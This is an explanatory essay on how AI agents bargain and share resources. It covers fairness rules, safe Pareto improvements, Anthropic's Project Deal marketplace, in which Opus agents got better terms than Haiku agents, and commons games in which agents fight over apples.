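Suppose the agents play 20 rounds, and each flexible agent chooses one of the two rules with equal probability each round until the agents match. They then stick with the same concert. If at least one agent is flexible, each attempt has an even chance of matching, so the agents lose one round on average.

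| Rules player 1 accepts | Rules player 2 accepts | Concert they settle on | Average total payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Egalitarian | none | (0, 0) |
| Both | Egalitarian | Stravinsky | (38, 38) |
| Utilitarian | Both | Bach | (76, 19) |
| Both | Both | either | (57, 28.5) |

If both agents insist on their own rule, either can make both better off by becoming flexible, but the flexible agent always ends up following the other's rule. When player 1 is flexible and player 2 insists on the egalitarian rule, player 1 gets 38 instead of the 76 it would get if player 2 adapted. Likewise, player 2 gets 19 if it adapts and 38 if player 1 does.

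The agents are therefore now bargaining over which standard of fairness to use. Each would like to insist on its own standard while the other adapts, but if both insist, they are back at (0, 0). An agent that is better at avoiding a breakdown may get its principal a worse split, even if that split is fair by some standard.

A preference for one rule can have much the same effect. If player 1 picks the utilitarian rule nine times in ten and player 2 picks evenly, they still lose only one round on average, but they settle on Bach nine times in ten. If player 2 instead picks the egalitarian rule nine times in ten, neither player gains an advantage, and they lose between four and five rounds on average.

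The rules a flexible agent accepts limit how far an opponent can push it. In the earlier game with efficient results of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function would choose (1, 11), so an agent that accepts only impartial rules would reject that result however firmly the opponent insisted.

This protection depends on knowing the opponent's payoffs. The amTFT agents knew these in the experiments, but real negotiators usually don't. An opponent could misstate its payoffs to make a greedy demand look fair under a fair rule.

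An agent that announces it will give way can even make a breakdown more likely. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A crash is the worst outcome for both. When Cobben and colleagues let models exchange messages before playing, crashes rose from 6 to 26 per cent, and with binding contracts they rose to 38 per cent. Models that learned the other driver would swerve often drove straight on.

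Stastny and colleagues also proposed training agents to discuss which principle to use. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) does something similar with 25 pairs of opposed characters, such as one that values speed and one that respects tradition. The agents must work out a single plan. Another model judges only whether both have explicitly agreed to it, so a plan could pass even if one agent gave up everything it valued.

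### Making a breakdown less harmful

Agents can keep their bargaining positions and agree in advance to make a failure to agree less harmful. In 2022 the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term safe Pareto improvement for changes of this kind. Such a change leaves no agent worse off, however they would have bargained, and makes someone better off in at least some cases. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

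A surrogate goal is one example. In a hypothetical case from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work, but if Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed.

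The number of threats, surrenders and refusals stays the same, so a tester who counted conflicts would see no improvement. Alice still wastes her $100, but Bob is no longer harmed.

A surrogate goal works only if Bob's agent responds to the substitute threat exactly as it would to the original. If it gives in to the substitute less often, Alice will prefer to threaten the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 101 pairs of threats. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training a model on the desired responses worked much better, as did splitting the task into three prompts. The first prompt has a model check whether the message contains a substitute threat, the second has it rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and the third has it respond to the rewritten version, with no indication that the threat was a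 substitute.

The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. When nobody was making a threat and the models could prevent money from being burned, the method changed their choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the specially trained models. However, the agents could only give in or refuse. If Bob could also run his own advertisements, it would be unclear what the equivalent response to burning money was. Alice also has no reason to change her threat unless she believes that the agent really cares about the money.

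### Keeping the incentives the same

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how two players could make a crash in Chicken less harmful. In its example, player 2 can also choose to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never do this voluntarily, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, so the players can use it in a binding agreement.

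Under the agreement, each player writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices at the same time. The written choices determine what the players actually do and what they pay each other.

| Written choices (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in the ordinary game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Dare, swerve | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Swerve, dare | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
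| Swerve, swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 to it, which changes the payoffs from (8, 0) to (5, 3). If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each gets −2 on average.

Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so all the differences between payoffs shrink by half. Swerving against a daring opponent now gains a player 5 instead of 10, and daring against a swerving opponent gains 1 instead of 2. Because the ratio between these gains is unchanged, Sauerberg and Oesterheld make the essential assumption that players will dare as often as in the ordinary game. If the crash payoff alone improved, players would have more reason to dare.

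These agreements can benefit only one player. In another example, player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 when it dares and player 2 swerves, and neither player can concede. The best agreement of this kind raises player 1's crash payoff from −9 to −6 and leaves player 2's at −9. It is still a safe Pareto improvement because player 2 is no worse off.

When an outsider is involved, avoiding conflict can do even less for the players' welfare. Suppose they play the ordinary game without the option to concede. They agree never to crash and sell someone a security that pays 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they swerve, receive 6 in total and pay the holder 24, so each ends with −9. Apart from what they received for the security, they are as badly off as if they had crashed.

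The players benefit from selling the security because they receive its price whatever happens. In the equilibrium where each player dares with probability one in six, both dare once in 36 games on average, and the security is worth about 0.67. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5.33 to 6, the highest the game allows.

When several safe improvements are available, the players may disagree about which to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made improvements more common in randomly generated games, but also tended to make choosing among them a harder bargaining problem. Two agents could therefore agree that the breakdown should be less harmful and still disagree about how to make it so.

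### A limit on the losses

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution. It proves that, under certain conditions, each agent can expect at least as much as it would get in the efficient outcome that is worst for it.

They give the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their principals. The first slot gives payoffs of (3, 1), the second (1, 3) and the third (1, 1). If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This can happen when each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. The efficient outcomes are the first two slots and lotteries between them. The least either principal gets in any of these is 1, so the floor is (1, 1), which the third slot provides.

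The agents in the theorem are computer programs that can read each other's code. They proceed in stages:

1. Each program has a default way of bargaining, and the two programs work out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
2. If the result is inefficient, each program lists other outcomes it would accept. All of them must be at least as good for both sides as the default result.
3. If the lists overlap, a rule chosen in advance picks an outcome from the overlap that is efficient among those available there.
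4. If they don't overlap, the default result stands.

The first assistant may be reluctant to list outcomes that are good for the second, because the rule might pick one of them instead of the first slot. But it can add outcomes that give the second principal no more than its floor of 1, provided the first principal does at least as well as before. If the second assistant does the same, the lists overlap at (1, 1) or something better for at least one side. Each program's list needs to depend on the other's code, because a fallback that helps against a stubborn opponent might displace a better deal with an accommodating one.

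The proof requires demanding conditions. The agents must know each other's payoffs, read each other's programs exactly and be able to commit to what the programs do. They must be able to reach intermediate payoffs, for instance by lottery. An agent must add outcomes to a list whenever doing so doesn't change its expected payoff. If the agents add only outcomes that both like at least as much as the original pick, the rule for picking an outcome must not leave either of them worse off. Each agent must also believe that its fallback won't lead the other to accept fewer deals.

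The condition about the other agent's response is the most doubtful. Without a fallback, an assistant facing a stubborn opponent gets 0 if it insists and 1 if it gives way. With the fallback, it gets 1 either way, so it no longer has a reason to give way. If both assistants expect a fallback, they may insist more often and end up at (1, 1) when one of them would otherwise have accepted the other's favourite slot. An agent could offer the fallback only to opponents that don't exploit it, but the published proof doesn't include such a safeguard.

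Even if all the conditions hold, the floor can be low. The next table gives the floor for the scheduling example, the concert game and the earlier dispute over 100 units. In the last row, the amount each side loses by fighting rises from 10 to 80.

| Situation | Payoffs after a breakdown | Payoffs the theorem guarantees | An efficient outcome better for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
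| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1.5) |
| Dispute, fighting costs each side 10 | (50, 30) | (50, 30) | (60, 40) |
| Dispute, fighting costs each side 80 | (−20, −40) | (0, 0) | (60, 40) |

In the concert game, the players could reach the floor with a lottery that gives Bach, Stravinsky and a mismatch equal chances. A shared coin toss between the two concerts would give each player 50% more. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that agents don't always have a reason to go beyond the floor. An agent that lists more generous outcomes risks ending up with one of them when it could have had its favourite.

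The guarantee does not prevent the less damaging fight over the 100 units. One efficient division gives A everything and another gives B everything, so each side's floor is 0, and both expect more than that from fighting. When the fight does 80 units of damage to each side, the guarantee spares A a net loss of 20 and B a net loss of 40, but both could still end with nothing even though there were 100 units to share. The lopsided deal of (95, 5) also satisfies the guarantee, because B's 5 units are more than its floor of 0.

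## Project Deal, a marketplace where stronger agents got better terms

Agents can also divide a gain unevenly because one of them bargains better, even when they don't disagree about fairness. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested this in a week-long marketplace at its San Francisco office, where AI agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees. *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes the results.

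Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for what the person had bought and sold. The agents traded on Slack, where software picked them at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in once trading began.

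The company ran the marketplace four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned that the models differed only after answering a survey about all four runs.

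Only one run was real, and everyone had Opus in it, so nobody lost real money because of a weaker agent. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to 19 ping-pong balls. The losses described below are what people would have lost if one of the mixed runs had been the real one.

### What a stronger agent was worth

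The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the models had performed equally well.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
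| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are large for such cheap goods, since the average item cost $20.05 and half cost $12 or less. In the real run, each person averaged about 5.4 deals, so losing $2.50 on each deal would have cost them about $13.50 over the week.

A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

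The price estimates compare sales of the same item, but the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents were better at finding promising buyers and sellers, the estimates may overstate how much better they bargained. In a cruder comparison of average prices, Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 and Opus buyers $18.63. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of a given item, probably in part because the two groups bought different things.

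Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics received about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. Once the researchers allowed for that, the remaining difference of about $1 could easily have been due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less either. A person represented by Haiku apparently couldn't make up for having the weaker model by giving it tougher instructions.

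### Peaceful trades with unknown gains

The marketplace involved no conflict. An agent that refused an offer kept its principal's goods and money, and no agent had the means to harm another. Most trades probably benefited both sides, since the agents had rough information about what their principals wanted to pay or receive.

It is harder to judge how evenly the traders shared the gains. For the bike, $38 and $65 are equally efficient prices, but which price is fairer depends on what the bike was worth to the buyer and the seller. The next table illustrates this with two invented pairs of values.

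| Least the seller would accept | Worth to the buyer | Gains at $38 (seller, buyer) | Gains at $65 (seller, buyer) | Price that gives equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $80 | (8, 42) | (35, 15) | $55 |
| $10 | $70 | (28, 32) | (55, 5) | $40 |

With the first pair of values, Opus's sale split the gain more evenly than Haiku's. With the second pair, Haiku's sale was almost even, while Opus took nearly all of the gain in its sale. The price differences therefore show that a person's terms depended on their agent, but not that Haiku users got less than half of the gain.

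The interviews give some idea of the real values, because sellers stated their minimum prices and buyers said what they would pay. But people may not know their own limits to within a few dollars, and a short interview misses a lot. For example, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The price may well have been within his limit, but a second snowboard was probably worth much less to him than the first.

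Efficiency is even harder to measure. The employees listed more than 500 items in the real run, and the agents made 186 deals. Some of the unsold items may not have been wanted by anyone else, in which case leaving them with their owners was efficient. Others may have been worth more to a colleague whose agent never found them. To tell the two cases apart, a tester would need to know what every item was worth to all 69 people.

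The extra deals that Opus users made don't settle the question either. Only one agent can buy a given bike, so an Opus user's extra purchase may be one that a Haiku user missed. Opus users could have made more deals without raising the total number.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel from September, measured people's preferences directly. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, and their agents traded for one they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well each agent understood its principal after a five-minute chat. The agents put 61 per cent of pairs of books in the right order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

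Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by inventing the preferences, as in the simulated retail negotiations. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) takes this approach and compares the trades agents identify with the gains they achieve. It raises the possibility that telling agents the exact values would help them find better trades but also lead them to make demands that favour one side or prevent a deal. Missing information held back the book market, but if this is right, supplying it could make the division of gains less even.

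### Ratings that missed the price gap

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06, both almost exactly in the middle. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Forty-six per cent of respondents said they would pay for such an agent.

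An average of 4 on this scale could mean that people thought each deal was fair, but it could also mean that half of them answered 1 and half answered 7. Asking each person how unfair the deal was to them, or reporting how widely the answers varied, would be more informative.

Baronchelli (2026) suggests in *Who governs the swarm?* that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage because they could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. This would be true of most real markets, but the survey showed participants their results from all four runs and asked them to rank these from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

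With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus before chance became an unlikely explanation. The ranking therefore doesn't rule out a moderate preference, which a larger survey might detect. People also compared whole bundles of different goods, and getting a more appealing item could easily outweigh paying a few dollars more. Because 17 of the 69 participants didn't finish the survey, the answers may not represent everyone.

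Ratings can respond strongly to terms other than price. When Yang and Nyarko had an AI intermediary add terms to people's signed agreements, those people rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who kept their first deal, even though the intermediary almost never changed the price. They had bargained for themselves and could compare the new terms with the old ones. In the office marketplace, agents did the bargaining, and nobody told the participants what a fair price was.

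A company that relied on satisfaction surveys or complaints would therefore have had little reason to suspect a problem. Searching the transcripts for threats wouldn't have helped much, because an agent can do badly by asking for too little, as Haiku did with the ruby. Either ruby sale could pass for ordinary haggling when read alone. The difference appears only when someone repeats the sale with the same goods and people but a different agent.

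### Unequal agents in other experiments

The marketplace was a small pilot with volunteers from one company, all unusually willing to let AI trade for them. It compared only two models, both from Anthropic, and Anthropic says it didn't make the setting especially competitive. Later work supports the finding that the choice of model matters. When Anthropic reran the book markets dozens of times, changing the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than changing its instructions.

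*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an earlier study of simulated consumer sales, similarly found that larger Qwen models got better prices as both buyers and sellers. The seller's model mattered considerably more than the buyer's in that study, while the two mattered almost equally in Project Deal.

A more capable model doesn't always get the larger share. Liang and Xu found that a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent of the surplus against a GPT-5.2 seller, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent against the same seller. But when the leading models of different companies met, Qwen's highly capable model kept only 27 per cent as a seller, while Gemini's kept 48 per cent. Someone who picked an agent by its general ability could therefore end up with a poor negotiator.

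People with the same model can also get unequal results. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents played seven bargaining games with and without their user's involvement. Payouts were 13.7 per cent higher on average when the user took part. Consulting the user at the start produced about half of this gain, and a user who was present but contributed nothing produced none. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, at 19.0 per cent, so the employees it represented in Project Deal might have done better if they had been able to advise it. In a real market, people with more time to advise their agents would have an advantage.

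### Is an advantage from skill unfair?

One view is that an uneven split is acceptable if it comes from better bargaining. Each side could have refused, and each presumably did better than it would have without a deal. People already profit from haggling well or hiring a good lawyer, and few would call every such profit unfair. Rewarding skill also encourages people to build and buy better agents, which can benefit both sides. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the stronger models created more value and made fewer contracts that lost money.

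The opposite view is that the bike's price should depend on the bike and on what it is worth to the two people. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions fit this view because they use only the parties' payoffs and disagreement payoffs, so changing an agent doesn't change the price they recommend. Each function can therefore select at most one of the two prices, $38 or $65. In his 1950 model, Nash assumed that the two bargainers were equally skilled, which isn't true when one has Opus and the other Haiku.

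In the mixed runs, the second view is more convincing. Users were assigned models at random, so the Opus users had done nothing to earn better terms. The Haiku users also didn't know they were at a disadvantage. A buyer who knowingly chose a free agent over an affordable paid one would have less reason to complain.

Many people may not have that choice. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) expect wide access to basic agents but lasting inequality in the most valuable uses, because companies can charge more for better planning and reliability. A rich user or a large firm can also run many agents at once. But they also argue that cheap agents could narrow existing gaps by comparing prices, spotting deceptive offers and negotiating for people who could never have hired a professional. A shopper with Haiku might get worse terms than one with Opus, but better terms than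 one bargaining alone.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether this inequality would be more troubling than existing kinds. It discusses two proposed remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability would protect Haiku users from Opus sellers, but it would also prevent them from buying anything those sellers offer, including the bike if its owner used Opus.

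Changing how a market sets prices could make bargaining skill less important. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions as a way for agents to allocate resources fairly. Several buyers wanted the ruby when Opus was selling it. If they had bid in an auction, the price would have depended less on whether the seller's agent opened at $60 or $40. An auction helps a seller less when only one buyer is interested, because no rival bid can raise the price.

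## A shared resource where fighting raised the harvest

None of the agents in Anthropic's marketplace could harm another. In an earlier experiment, agents could knock each other out of the game, and the group gathered more food after they learned to do so. The paper reporting it, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017), models shared resources, such as fisheries and pastures, that shrink with use. Each user gets the full benefit of taking more, while everyone shares the damage, so users may ruin the resource even though all of them would be better off if it survived. This outcome is called the tragedy of the commons.

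### The commons game

Twelve agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth one point. A game lasts 1,000 steps, after which the apples return to their starting positions. During the game, the chance that a collected apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. At each step, the chance is 10 per cent with five or more, 5 per cent with three or four, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none. Agents that strip a patch bare therefore lose it for the rest of the game.

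Agents can also fire a beam that takes anyone it hits out of the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change anyone's points, but the victim misses apples it could have collected, and the attacker loses time chasing and aiming. This is conflict, since the attacker gives up something of value to harm a rival.

The agents can't talk or make agreements. Each learns separately, by reinforcement learning, to collect as many apples as it can for itself.

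Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures of how the group as a whole is doing. N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps, and Rᵢ is the number of apples that agent i collects:

- efficiency = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T
- equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × total apples)
- sustainability = the average step at which an agent collects its apples, averaged over the agents
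- peace = N − (total steps that agents spend removed from the game) / T

"Efficiency" is the utilitarian total per step, so it can rise while some agents lose. Equality is 1 when everyone collects the same amount and 1/12 when one of the twelve takes everything. Sustainability is about 500 if agents harvest steadily throughout the game, and about 250 if they do so but run out halfway. Peace is 12 if nobody is ever hit, and 9 if an average of three agents are out of the game at any time.

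### Peace, collapse and recovery

At the start of training, the agents wandered at random and picked up whatever apples they came across. Plenty of apples remained, and efficiency was close to its peak. Over roughly the first 900 games, the agents learned to head for dense patches. They found no use for the beam and stopped firing it, so peace rose steadily.

Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped patches faster than the apples could regrow. At the worst point, no apples were left halfway through a game. The group was collecting less than half as many apples as when it had moved at random. Anyone tracking only peace would have seen steady improvement leading up to this collapse.

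After about 1,500 games, the agents learned that hitting a rival when apples are scarce leaves more for the attacker. They gradually started hitting rivals when apples were plentiful too. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels.

Fighting helped because it reduced the number of agents harvesting at once. Suppose a patch can regrow nine apples in the time each agent takes to pick one. Twelve agents would pick twelve, leaving fewer apples and slowing the regrowth, so the next round would do even more damage. If the beam keeps three agents out of the game, the other nine pick nine apples and the patch survives.

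Perolat and colleagues checked this explanation by repeating the experiment without the beam. The agents couldn't fight, but they often used up the apples before the game ended, and sustainability finished considerably lower than in the run with fighting.

### Territory and inequality

An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably, because any apple it left to regrow would still be there for it later. To see whether an agent could gain similar control in a group, the researchers gave the beam to only one of the twelve. That agent took over part of the map, drove the others away and kept its apples growing. It collected more than the unarmed agents, which mostly exhausted the rest of the map.

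When all twelve agents had the beam, how evenly they shared the harvest depended on the map's walls. On maps divided into regions with one entrance each, an agent that learned early to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. On one such map, where apples grew faster in one region than in the others, the other agents never caught up. Adding entrances or removing the walls eliminated this early advantage and made the harvest more equal.

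The peace measure can fail to detect this kind of control. If other agents learned to stay away from a guarded region, its owner would rarely need to fire, so measured peace would be high even though the threat of force kept them out. A similar threat can underlie peace between armed states.

### Whether restraint would have done better

The recovery shows that fighting can be better than peaceful overuse, but not that it is efficient. A beam hit stops an agent from harvesting for 25 steps. If the agent had instead stood still for those steps, which the rules allow, the effect on the apples would have been much the same, and its attacker would have had more time to harvest. So for almost any game with fighting, there is a peaceful game in which no agent collects less and some collect more.

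Getting agents to stand aside is difficult because each would rather harvest while the others wait, and these agents had no way to agree on turns or enforce them. If the agents can't restrain themselves, fighting may be the best outcome the group can reach.

Even then, the agents fought more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues estimated the reward agents would get if each had to choose between a learned strategy that used the beam and one that didn't. Late in training, an agent got more reward by using the beam whatever the others chose, so in equilibrium everyone used it. But average reward was highest when seven agents didn't use it. If the agents had drawn lots before each game to choose those seven, each could have expected more reward than when everyone fought.

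In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) estimated the payoffs in a two-agent version. The table shows each agent's average points per step, after a small time penalty.

| Behaviour | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks, and both sometimes wait for regrowth | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 |
| Both attack and overharvest | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.12 |
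| Only the first attacks and overharvests | (0.9, −0.01) | 0.89 |

Moving from mutual attack to mutual restraint is a Pareto improvement that makes both agents five times better off. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain comes from ending the attacks, because the agents also stop overharvesting.

The utilitarian function ranks the one-sided attack first because it has the highest total, even though the victim's payoff is negative. The egalitarian function ranks mutual restraint first. But the victim contributes to the high total only by being out of the way. If the agents took turns harvesting alone, and the waiting agent interfered no more than a victim does, each would average about 0.445. On these figures, both would do better by taking turns than under mutual restraint, and neither would need to attack.

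Evidence from *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) suggests that larger groups can also learn restraint. Wu and Silva trained groups of ten agents on a similar game called Harvest. An agent's reputation rose when others saw it leave one of the last two apples in view. It fell when they saw it take such an apple or fire at an agent in good standing. Agents earned extra reward for a good reputation, but Wu and Silva measured success only by the apples collected.

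Agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each. Without reputations, the average peaked near 67 early in training and fell to about 50. The groups with reputations were also more peaceful, so peace and efficiency rose together here. But the extra reward discouraged both overharvesting and attacks, so this experiment can't separate the effect of less overharvesting from the effect of fewer attacks either.

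Of the three versions of Wu and Silva's system, the one in which agents shared opinions with the whole group collected the most apples, but its harvest was less equal and its agents slightly less peaceful than when they shared opinions only with neighbours or not at all. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and so struggled to recover. Sharing opinions only with neighbours kept most of the gain in sustainability without this loss of equality.

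More capable models don't automatically show restraint. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in a shared orchard with hidden rules about which apples were valuable and how fast they regrew. The agents worked in teams of five copies of the same model and couldn't communicate. Every team eventually used up the apples. The strongest model described the dilemma in its notes but still failed to avoid it. In mixed teams, a single cooperative agent couldn't save the orchard.

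### When attacks protect the resource

Counting hostile acts also hides who is causing the damage. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of test scenarios for groups of agents, includes one in which two visitors enter an orchard and harvest unsustainably but never attack anyone. The residents can protect the apples by limiting their own harvest and hitting the visitors with a beam when they come too close to a patch. Every hostile act then comes from the agents preserving the resource. Standing aside could replace the beam only if the visitors were willing to do it.

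Whether attacks can help depends on how the resource grows. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to control ten agents in Gathering, a related game where eaten apples reappear after 25 steps. Agents can't exhaust this supply, so removing a rival doesn't save apples for later, and fighting mostly wastes time.

Gallego told the models to maximise the average reward and let them revise their programs three times. In some runs the models received only the reward, while in others they also received the scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In the programs Gallego examined, a model given all the scores divided the map into territories and never used the beam. A model given only the reward also created territories but added elaborate rules for combat.

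In Gathering, the extra information barely changed efficiency, which went from 3.47 to 3.53 for Claude and from 4.58 to 4.59 for Gemini. It helped more in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents give up harvesting time to clean a river. Gemini's efficiency there rose from 1.79 to 2.75 and its equality from 0.13 to 0.54. According to Gallego, a low reward could mean either too little cleaning or too much, and the other scores helped the model tell which.

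*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses the same four measures. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps efficiency and equality but replaces the other two with measures of how much work agents do for the group and how evenly they share that work.

Reporting the measures separately shows where they disagree. Altmann and colleagues compared MATE and DRIVE, two ways of letting agents reward or penalise each other, in a version of Harvest with twelve agents. When the researchers gradually reduced the rewards during training, MATE agents harvested much less sustainably than before, while DRIVE agents' behaviour hardly changed. But MATE agents were more peaceful than DRIVE agents, so MATE would have looked better if the researchers had reported only peace.

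### One score for a whole society

Some researchers combine such measures into a single number. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, define a Stability Score for a small society of AI agents:

- score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and a negative result counts as 0. Productivity is how much of two building projects the society completes, and survival is the share of agents alive at the end. Conflict is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1.

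In the society, six language-model agents in two teams gather wood, stone and gems for 40 turns. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the agent that has contributed the least. At most two agents can survive, so the highest possible score is 0.6.

Kumar and colleagues compared four sets of rules, which they call constitutions. They found the fourth by having a language model repeatedly revise the rules and keeping the versions that scored well.

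| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved by repeated revision | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

Under these weights, each of the first ten attacks or thefts lowers the score by 0.02, as much as losing 4 percentage points of productivity. Any after that add no further conflict penalty. The conflict term counts the theft of one piece of wood the same as a killing, although a killing may also reduce survival. It also doesn't distinguish attacks that protect the group's work from attacks that destroy it.

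Suppose three societies resemble the stages of the commons game, and each has a survival rate of one third. The next table shows their scores with the original weight on conflict and with half that weight.

| Society | Productivity | Conflict | Score, weight 0.2 | Score, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful overuse | 40% | 0% | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Fighting that limits the harvest | 75% | 100% | 0.275 | 0.375 |
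| Peaceful restraint | 90% | 0% | 0.550 | 0.550 |

With the original weight, the society that peacefully ruins its resource scores higher than the one that fights and produces almost twice as much. Halving the weight reverses their order. Restraint ranks first with either weight, so the weight matters only when restraint can't be achieved.

Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights and found that the evolved constitution always beat the helpful, harmless and honest one, which always beat sabotage. This ranking was guaranteed, because the winner in each comparison was at least as good on all three quantities. The check is therefore little help in deciding how to weigh productivity against peace when they conflict.

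Optimising the score also affected the reasons given in the rules for avoiding violence. One evolved rule forbids attacks and thefts unless the agent is attacked in the same turn, and the stated reason is that "Minimizing conflict protects score." An agent that took this reason literally would have no objection to an attack that raised the score.

The score doesn't directly measure fairness, so a society in which one survivor held nearly everything could score as well as an equal one. Kumar and colleagues intend the survival term to protect the worst-off, but the simulation eliminates four agents whatever the others do, and survival was the same under three of the four constitutions.

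Rules that score well in one setting can require wasteful cooperation in another. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) used the Stability Score in a game where six players put tokens into a pool that grows by half, then share it equally. The evolved rules required agents to contribute all ten of their tokens each round and to punish those that didn't. The researchers then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter. If all six players contributed ten tokens, each would now get back 7.5, so they would all be better off keeping their tokens.

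The evolved rules still required full contributions and now scored lowest, at 0.477. Agents with no rules scored 0.513, and agents that discussed and voted on their own rules scored 0.536. Niranjani and colleagues describe the conflict term in this game as free-riding within a team. Under that description, the term would penalize agents for keeping tokens even when contributing them destroys value.

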